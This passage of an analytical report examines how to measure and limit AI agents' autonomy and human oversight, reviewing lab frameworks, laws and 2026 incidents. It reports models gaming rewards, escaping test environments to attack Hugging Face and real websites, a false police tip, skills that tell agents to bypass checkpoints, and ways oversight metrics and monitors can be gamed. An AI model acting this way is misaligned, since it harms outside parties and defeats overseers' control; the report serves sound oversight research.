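|---|---|---|
| Fewer interventions | The agent makes fewer mistakes | People have stopped checking |
| More auto-approval | Users have learned which work is safe to delegate | Users are tired of prompts |
| More interruptions | Users are watching closely | The agent goes wrong more often |
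| Longer runs | The agent can finish harder tasks | The agent is stuck and nobody has noticed |

Other evidence can help distinguish between the explanations. While interventions by Anthropic's staff fell 39 percent, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which suggests that the agent had improved. But Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded, and an agent can complete a task and still delete something it should have left alone.

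Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17 percent). None of the five most common reasons refers to a harmful action. Users who interrupt more often are evidently paying some attention, but this doesn't show that they would recognise a dangerous command.

The median turn length can hide the turns that matter most. Suppose 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes. If the long turn grows to eight hours, the median is still 45 seconds, although that turn now takes up 39 percent of the agent's total working time. An organisation should therefore report the longest turns separately and record what the agent did in them.

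Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the time a person would need and the second is how long the agent ran. METR's estimate is also for a 50 percent success rate, which few people would accept from an agent working unsupervised on a production database.

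Giving successive versions of an agent the same tasks can show whether the agent has changed or only its work has. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does this by counting the actions in each completed task that a person would have to approve because a security policy cannot clear them automatically. If a new version needs fewer approvals for the same tasks under the same policy, it can work with less human input. The method assumes that the person would approve those actions, so it measures how much human review the agent needs but not the quality of that review.

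### Later figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. When Claude also made most of the decisions about what to do, it took about 16 actions per prompt. It took about five actions per prompt for novices and 12 for experts, so the people best able to spot a mistake also let it do more between prompts. The study excludes non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and agents probably have the most autonomy there.

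OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Even if the researchers had done nothing but supervise, they could have given each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes of attention. The report also says that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The rest involved none, but the figure does not show whether anyone was watching.

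Claude Code's change of default in August 2026 makes the February figures harder to update. In February, users had to turn auto-approval on, so its share of sessions was some evidence of what they chose. A higher share today could reflect Anthropic's decision instead. Anyone continuing the series would have to separate users who chose a mode from those who accepted the default, and actions checked by an automated reviewer from unchecked actions.

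### Six measures of human oversight

A company could track its agents with six measures that cover what people see, what they catch and what the agents may do without them.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Review share, by severity | Actions of a given severity that a person examined before they took effect ÷ all actions of that severity |
| Catch rate | Planted harmful actions that the reviewer stopped ÷ planted harmful actions put before the reviewer |
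| Time to stop | Time when someone halted a harmful action − time when it started |
| Unreviewed irreversible share | Irreversible actions that no person reviewed in advance ÷ all irreversible actions |
| Breadth of standing permissions | Items on a fixed list of risky effects that stored rules let the agent cause without review ÷ all items on the list |
| Settings changed | Oversight settings that differ from the reference version ÷ all oversight settings in either version |

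Severity and reversibility need separate measures because one doesn't determine the other. Shutting down a hospital's booking system for an hour is severe but reversible, while an embarrassing email to one customer is minor but can't be unsent.

Estimating the catch rate precisely requires a large test. If reviewers stop 14 of 100 planted actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 22 percent. If they stop 140 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 12 and 16 percent. The company should also report how many harmless actions its reviewers refuse. It should report an automated reviewer's results separately, because combining its catches with people's would hide a decline in human oversight.

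The company should report the median time to stop a harmful action, the times for the slowest tenth of cases, and the number of harmful actions that nobody stopped. Leaving out the unstopped actions would make responses look fast even in a badly monitored system.

The number of listed effects that an agent's allow rules permit is more informative than the number of rules. A programmer might have 40 narrow rules that permit only three of the 200 effects on the list, while a colleague's single rule for Python commands permits nearly all of them. The list should name effects, such as deleting a folder or sending a file to an outside address, rather than the commands that cause them.

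For the last measure, the company should count loosened and tightened settings separately. Otherwise, a release that adds five trivial checks and removes an important one would count as six changes.

The same company usually designs the agent, collects the data and benefits from a good result, so it should expect pressure to make each measure look better.

| Measure | Data needed | How someone could game it |
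|---|---|---|
| Review share | A log of actions with severity ratings and human decisions | Rate dangerous actions as minor, or bundle many actions into one approval |
| Catch rate | Realistic planted actions, which the system blocks before they can do harm | Plant obvious cases, or warn reviewers about the test |
| Time to stop | Start and stop times from incidents and drills | Start the clock at the first alert instead of at the harmful action |
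| Unreviewed irreversible share | A list of irreversible actions and a record of who reviewed them | Call a payment reversible because the recipient might return it |
| Breadth of permissions | Every stored rule, and a fixed list of effects | Choose effects that the rules do not cover |
| Settings changed | The full settings of the current and reference versions | Keep a setting's name but change what it does, or reset the reference |

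A click on "approve" is weak evidence that someone examined an action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent has more autonomy than its settings imply if people approve its actions as a formality. It recommends looking at how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice planted errors. For example, a company should not count a 300-line change as reviewed if the reviewer approved it in two seconds. For agents that hand over control only when they run into trouble, the paper also measures how long people take to acknowledge the handover and to gain competent control.

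Comparing settings can miss other changes too. Many agents can load "skills", files of instructions for a particular kind of task. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that the agent's software enforces some checkpoints, while others exist only because an instruction tells the agent to ask. A skill can remove the second kind without changing any setting. It can also tell the agent to bypass an enforced checkpoint, for instance by adding a "force" option to a command. A company comparing two versions of an agent should therefore compare their instruction files as well as their settings.

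### When only the volume of work changes

A company can lose most of its human review without changing any permission, default or instruction. Suppose its staff check a sample of an agent's actions before they take effect and have time for 800 a week. The agent's workload then doubles three times as it becomes popular. In the table, 0.8 percent of the agent's actions are assumed to be irreversible, as in Anthropic's API sample.

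| Actions per week | Actions reviewed | Review share | Irreversible actions | Irreversible actions unreviewed if the sample is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 80 | 74 |
| 20,000 | 800 | 4% | 160 | 154 |
| 40,000 | 800 | 2% | 320 | 314 |
| 80,000 | 800 | 1% | 640 | 634 |

The breadth of permissions and the number of changed settings stay the same. The catch rate may not change either, since each reviewer is as careful as before. Only the review share and the number of unreviewed irreversible actions show what has happened. The *unreviewed irreversible share* rises only from 92 to 99 percent, so the company should also report the number of these actions.

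But the fall from 8 to 1 percent makes little difference to how many harmful actions are stopped. If one action in 5,000 is harmful and reviewers recognise half of the harmful ones they see, they stop about one every 12 weeks at all four stages. The number of harmful actions rises from two a week to 16, and nearly all of them get through at every stage. Random checks never protected the company much, and the extra harm comes almost entirely from the increase in work.

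The company could use the same 800 reviews far better by checking irreversible actions first. It could then review all 640 irreversible actions in the last row, although it would still review only 1 percent of actions overall. If the number of irreversible actions doubled again, to 1,280, the staff would miss 480 a week. This approach also requires software that can identify irreversible actions. If the software fails to flag a tenth of them, about 64 of the 640 will probably go ahead unreviewed.

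*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise accepts that people cannot approve every step as agents' tasks get longer. It recommends requiring human decisions based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. But an agent may have a good record partly because people corrected it, so a company should check how often they did so before removing those people from the process.

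The review backlogs at Meta and Anthropic show that human attention is already limited in practice. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects and found that the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The share of changes that another person reviewed held steady at about 80 percent where the researchers detected no AI use, and was typically about eight points lower where they detected it. But the number of review comments per line fell to 36 percent of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46 percent for other changes. Contributors who showed signs of using AI roughly tripled their output, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments on their work as before.

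A company that tracked only its review share could miss this loss of attention. But the evidence for the loss is indirect, because good code needs fewer comments and reviewers may have moved their discussions elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only when it left a trace, so some of the other changes were probably AI-assisted too.

### Measuring automation inside AI labs

AI companies use agents to build their next models, so an error that nobody catches could end up in a model that millions of people use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the extent of this automation and its effect on oversight. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. The gap widens if the need grows while the oversight achieved stays the same. Automation could also narrow the gap,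 since agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept.

Several of the proposed metrics concern oversight directly.

| Metric | What the company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often its safeguards catch an AI system told to sabotage research | A system acting on instructions in a test may not behave like one that misbehaves unprompted |
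| High-stakes decisions | How much AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Researchers' time | How much time people spend reviewing AI's work | Time does not show mental effort |
| Oversight retrospectives | How many defects AI-generated work contained, by level of review | Someone has to find the defects eventually |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems tried to undermine real research | A system that hides its actions will lower the count |

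Chan and colleagues also propose listing what AI systems may do at each level of human approval. This is one of the easier metrics to start with, but the list would not have changed during the volume example. They therefore recommend combining metrics. For instance, greater use of AI in important decisions would be more worrying if defects in its work were also rising.

In a limited retrospective, Anthropic examined bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and concluded that an automated reviewer could have stopped about a third of them before release, according to The Decoder. This suggests that the reviewer is a useful addition to the checks Anthropic had at the time, though it would still have missed most of those bugs.

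Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their own research in 2026. They classified the work using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates how far AI can automate each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to what its internal risk teams have.

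Bodkin and colleagues report that by August, Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. They object that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it, and that neither company measures whether its staff understand what they approve.

One proposed test of whether staff understand the research they are responsible for is a "comprehension audit". An independent auditor would choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain its design, results and weaknesses without help from AI. The auditor would give them little notice so that they could not prepare. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, the same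 confidence would require 90 audits. A trial with 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150. No lab has tried the method yet, and staff who can explain their work in a meeting may still miss a harmful change during routine work.

The public has so far found it hard to verify outside checks of such figures. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR later examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised if the true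 pace were 1.3 or three times the earlier one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. Access to private data did not settle every question for the evaluators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

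### What a provider cannot see

A company that sells access to a model knows much less about its customers' agents than about its own products. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it cannot tell how long most of its customers' agents run or how their actions build on one another. It also often cannot tell real actions from tests. Its sample included agents ordering cryptocurrency trades, but the researchers could not determine whether the trades took place, and they suspected that many apparent data thefts were security exercises.

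Sampling individual tool calls also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. A coding agent that edits 500 files counts 500 times, while one that makes a single large payment counts once. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, so the average risk across the sample is a poor guide to the risk of agents in hospitals or banks. The privacy rules excluded types of activity with too few customers, which could include some of the most unusual and dangerous uses.

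Customers' tools don't always give them the data they need to measure how much autonomy their agents have. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found six products whose agents often start work in response to events, such as an incoming email, and finish it without human involvement. Six of the 30 showed users a summary of the agent's reasoning but no detailed record of its actions, which would make it hard to calculate the share of actions that people review. Some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents or withdraw the deployment, but not stop a single agent. A manager who suspects that one agent is misbehaving may therefore take longer to stop it, because that would mean shutting down all the others too.

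Customers could also examine the code that connects a model to its tools. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from this code without running the agent, which is cheaper and safer than a live test. The code can show that a payment requires a person's approval, but not whether that person reads the request before approving it.

The six measures would therefore have to come mostly from customers, who know what their staff reviewed and which actions they could undo. A provider could build the logging into its tools and ask customers to return only the totals for each level of severity, so it would not have to read their conversations. Customers with weak oversight would have the least reason to take part, so the provider would have to allow for that before treating the combined figures as typical.

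## What makes an AI lab stop or reverse an autonomy increase

An AI lab that measures its agents' autonomy still needs a reason to act on the measurements, which can come from a safety framework, a law or an incident. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI halted work and took access away from their models. In the best-documented cases, they acted because someone had found a problem, not because of a limit on total change.

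### What the labs' own frameworks require

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing the most severe risks from its AI models. Most of the requirements apply once a model becomes capable of something dangerous. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards. Letting the same model do more without asking for permission may not cross a capability threshold.

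| Question | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, for models much riskier than those already covered | Yes, for significant agents that greatly extend capability | Yes, for large-scale use of models that could automate AI research |
| Does a gradual widening of permissions trigger a review? | Not by itself, but the next scheduled report must cover noteworthy changes in safeguards | Only if a significant change makes the existing reports inapplicable | No specific trigger |
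| What is the comparison? | The previous report | The existing reports | Fixed capability levels |
| Who can refuse? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, whom the board can overrule | A corporate governance body |

Google DeepMind's levels are fixed, so they cannot shift from one release to the next. But they measure a model's abilities, and a company can give an agent more permissions without changing those abilities.

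Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a "Risk Report" every three to six months. Each report covers all public models and some internal ones, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This schedule is useful because it brings gradual changes up for review even if nobody thought them important. However, Anthropic compares its safeguards with those in the previous report, so the baseline moves with each report.

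One of the policy's thresholds depends partly on permissions. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. Giving an agent more access could therefore take a company over the threshold, but the policy gives no figure for how much access counts as extensive.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, have to approve a report only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks. The trust can also request an outside review. About once a year, another organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

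Anthropic used to have a more direct safeguard against accumulated change. From October 2024 until February 2026, its policy called for a full reassessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and similar improvements had accumulated since the last one, even if no single improvement was large. The trigger was based on calendar time and concerned the model's abilities rather than its permissions. The interval was originally three months, but Anthropic (2026) explains that it doubled the interval to avoid rushed work after finishing one set of evaluations three days late.

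The scheduled Risk Reports replaced this trigger. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a new public model if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. That analysis can appear in a system card, the safety document that comes with each release. The baseline for comparison can therefore rise with every release, and a series of small gains might never count as significant. The next Risk Report would still have to cover their combined result.

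Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed quickly, with five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic promises to record how each version differs from the one before, and it keeps the old versions online so that readers can make longer comparisons. The policy has changed substantially since the first version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next risk level. The current version promises delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace. The same argument applies to any lab considering whether to limit its agents' autonomy when other labs do not.

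OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is written largely around legal requirements. It says it overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework, which the company still uses. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk.

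The rule on integrations comes closest to requiring a new report when an agent gets wider permissions. Connecting an agent to a payment system could require one even though the model is the same. But OpenAI judges whether the risk has increased, and ten integrations that each add a little risk might all go ahead without a new report.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September 2026 that companies be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This stricter approach would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on the framework.

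### What the law adds

GovAI says the labs' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This may be why the two state laws also focus on severe risks and company policies rather than on permissions that widen gradually.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use. They must send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, and must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. The law does not give the state power to approve or refuse a release. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but generally requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

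The EU AI Act has two more relevant provisions, both for systems it classes as high-risk. The provision on human oversight, as the Singapore Consensus summarises it (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), requires that a person be able to interrupt the system with a stop button and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The other requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

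The original assessment is a better baseline than the previous release. But the provider is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and a general coding agent is usually not a high-risk system under the Act. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027.

### Reversals in 2026

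The table covers six occasions when a lab stopped or reversed something. Some concern training rather than agents' permissions, but they show what prompts a lab to act.

| What the lab did | What revealed the problem | How long detection took | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid part of a training run, February | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards | About three days of training | Flawed training tasks |
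| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, April | A review backlog and an accidental training error | Probably months | Accumulated change |
| OpenAI paused staff access to a long-running model, by July | Failures during a limited internal trial | The length of the trial | Behaviour that earlier tests had missed |
| OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack | Unexpected model behaviour, and Hugging Face's report of an attack | About two months after the first warning sign | Weak containment and missing monitoring |
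| Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests after 30 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to seven months | A single misconfiguration |
| Anthropic suspended live web access for internal evaluations, October | Anthropic's investigation of its models' actions | About two months in one case | Standing access to real websites |

The April freeze is the clearest example of accumulated change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring the company was producing training environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model can earn rewards, faster than it could vet them. While tracing an accidental training error, staff also found problems caused by "messy code accumulating over time". Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of its environments. Each flagged environment had to meet an agreed specification,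 not just match its previous version, and pass a new review before it could return.

Even that system depended on people acting on its warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

The same month, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and it blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. The effort was large and expensive, but Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

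In July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that the first search missed. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

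Anthropic had relied mostly on the test environment's configuration to contain models, so one mistake was enough to let a model out. Comparing the settings with an earlier version would not have revealed the mistake if it had been there from the start, so someone had to test whether the environment was sealed. Anthropic now asks its partners to run that test before every evaluation and to use a monitor that can stop the evaluation.

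Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately allowed internet access in its cybersecurity tests, as was then standard. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default. The old default may have been reasonable for weaker models, but the same access can become more dangerous as models become more capable, because they can do more with it.

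Anthropic's October suspension also concerned standing access. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, among other unintended actions. Some cases involved US government sites, and Anthropic says the impact was minimal. Fortune reported in October that in one July case Claude had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site, and the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

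In response, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This was a reversal, but it would not prevent similar actions during ordinary internal use, where some of the cases occurred. There is no public evidence that Anthropic had widened the access gradually.

### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face attack

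In July 2026, OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

There had been warning signs. OpenAI's technical report says that agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. The outage would have been hard to miss, but its cause may not have been obvious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the attack mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

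OpenAI had disabled some safeguards during the tests to measure the models' full capabilities. It says in its technical report that its production safeguards would have recognised the attack as unsafe. The company therefore had a check that would probably have worked, but did not apply it to one of its riskiest activities. The exemption had a good reason, but it became more dangerous as the models improved. The incident was neither a single misconfiguration nor a clear case of accumulated permissions.

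OpenAI made several changes over the next four months:

- **August:** It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. SecurityWeek reports that it also redesigned its network so that one compromised workload could not open a route to the internet.
- **October:** OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments for training and evaluation. The company used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in them, and resumed frontier training with the new defences.
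- **November:** OpenAI said it now monitored all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This limit is useful, but it doesn't include the time taken to recognise a fault, which may be much longer, as it was at Knight Capital. The new monitoring may help more because it can halt work automatically if a model reaches the internet.

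OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had not covered, so the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and gave users more ways to see and control the model's work. The trial exposed the problem while few people were using the model.

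### Earning autonomy and losing it again

Bengio and colleagues advise relaxing approval requirements for reliable agents, on the principle that autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default". Following this principle is better than loosening a default because users dislike prompts. It also avoids the mistake of keeping a tedious check on an agent that has proved reliable.

However, the principle describes only how approval requirements can be relaxed. Even if every decision to relax them rests on evidence, some will be wrong by chance, and a rule that never tightens requirements can't correct those errors. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one action out of 1,000, and a company permanently removes an approval prompt after 1,000 actions without a serious mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the agent has a 37 percent chance of passing on one attempt and a 75 percent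 chance of passing at least once in three.

A good safety record also applies only to the conditions in which the agent was tested. A year of safe file editing is not evidence that an agent can handle payments, and a new model under the same product name has no record of its own.

Bengio and colleagues partly answer this objection elsewhere. They want operators to be able to slow, pause, isolate or shut down an agent, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. But these measures address a particular problem, and the agent may get its old permissions back once that problem has passed. A two-way rule would restore the approval requirement after a serious incident or a major change to the model or its tools. Meta's RADAR already has such a rule for runbooks that cause production incidents.

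### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal that combines safeguards from other industries with lessons from the 2026 incidents. No lab is known to use all of it.

1. **Register every change.** Before a team changes a permission, a default, an automated reviewer or an instruction about when to ask, it adds the change to a register. Software compares the agent's real settings with the register every night and reports any difference.
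2. **Name a reference version.** The company chooses an earlier version whose human oversight it has tested with planted harmful actions and found acceptable.
3. **Limit the total change.** For example, the chance that a person stops a planted harmful action may not fall more than a quarter below the reference. Irreversible actions get a separate limit.
4. **Fix the review date.** Every three months, or after ten releases if that comes sooner, the company tests the complete agent. The test includes the real environment, the current volume of work and the stop controls.
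5. **Give an outside reviewer the power to refuse.** The reviewer does not report to the product team and can restore the reference settings. Only a named executive can overrule the reviewer, in writing, with a copy to the board.

An entry in the register might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Evaluation agents get live web access by default |
| Reason | Tests of research skills need current pages |
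| What a person no longer checks | Forms that the agent submits to outside websites |
| Setting in the reference version | No web access |
| Total since the reference | Nine settings loosened, two tightened |
| Owner and expiry | Head of evaluations, 90 days |
| How to reverse it | Block outbound traffic, last tested on 3 March |

The register should also list existing exemptions, including those unchanged for years. OpenAI's disabled safeguards and the UK institute's internet access would then have come up for renewal as the models became more capable, though someone might still have renewed them. The register would not have included the misconfigured environment at Anthropic's partner, because nobody knew about it. Only the test of the real environment could have found it, and only if the test covered partners. Behaviour nobody has seen before would still require monitoring and small trials.

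Testing would be expensive. Four tests a year, each the size of Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, would take about 4,200 hours if each tester's session lasted an hour. That is more than two full-time employees work in a year. The company would also need reviewers who understood the product well enough to question its makers.

Delay can also make people less safe. In the earlier example, a programmer who answers 200 prompts a day allows about 11 more dangerous actions a year than the automated reviewer does. Delaying the automated reviewer by three months would let through almost three more dangerous actions per programmer. The limit should therefore trigger a decision rather than an automatic ban. If planted tests show that a replacement catches more dangerous actions, whoever reviews the change should be able to approve it within days and openly record the loss of human oversight.

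The procedure could fail in several ways. Teams might treat the limit as an allowance and use all of it, or describe a new power as a minor extension of an old one, as Boeing did with MCAS. The reviewer might come to share the product team's view of what is normal. Executives under pressure from a competitor might overrule every refusal or weaken the procedure. Requiring the board to approve changes to the procedure, and comparing each new version with the first, would make weakening it harder but not impossible.

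A lab could test the idea cheaply on its last two years of releases. An outside reviewer would rebuild the register, choose a reference and mark which changes the limit would have stopped. The lab could then check what happened after each change. If most of the changes marked as stopped made the agent safer, the limit is too strict or measures the wrong thing. If serious incidents followed changes that passed easily, the limit is too loose.
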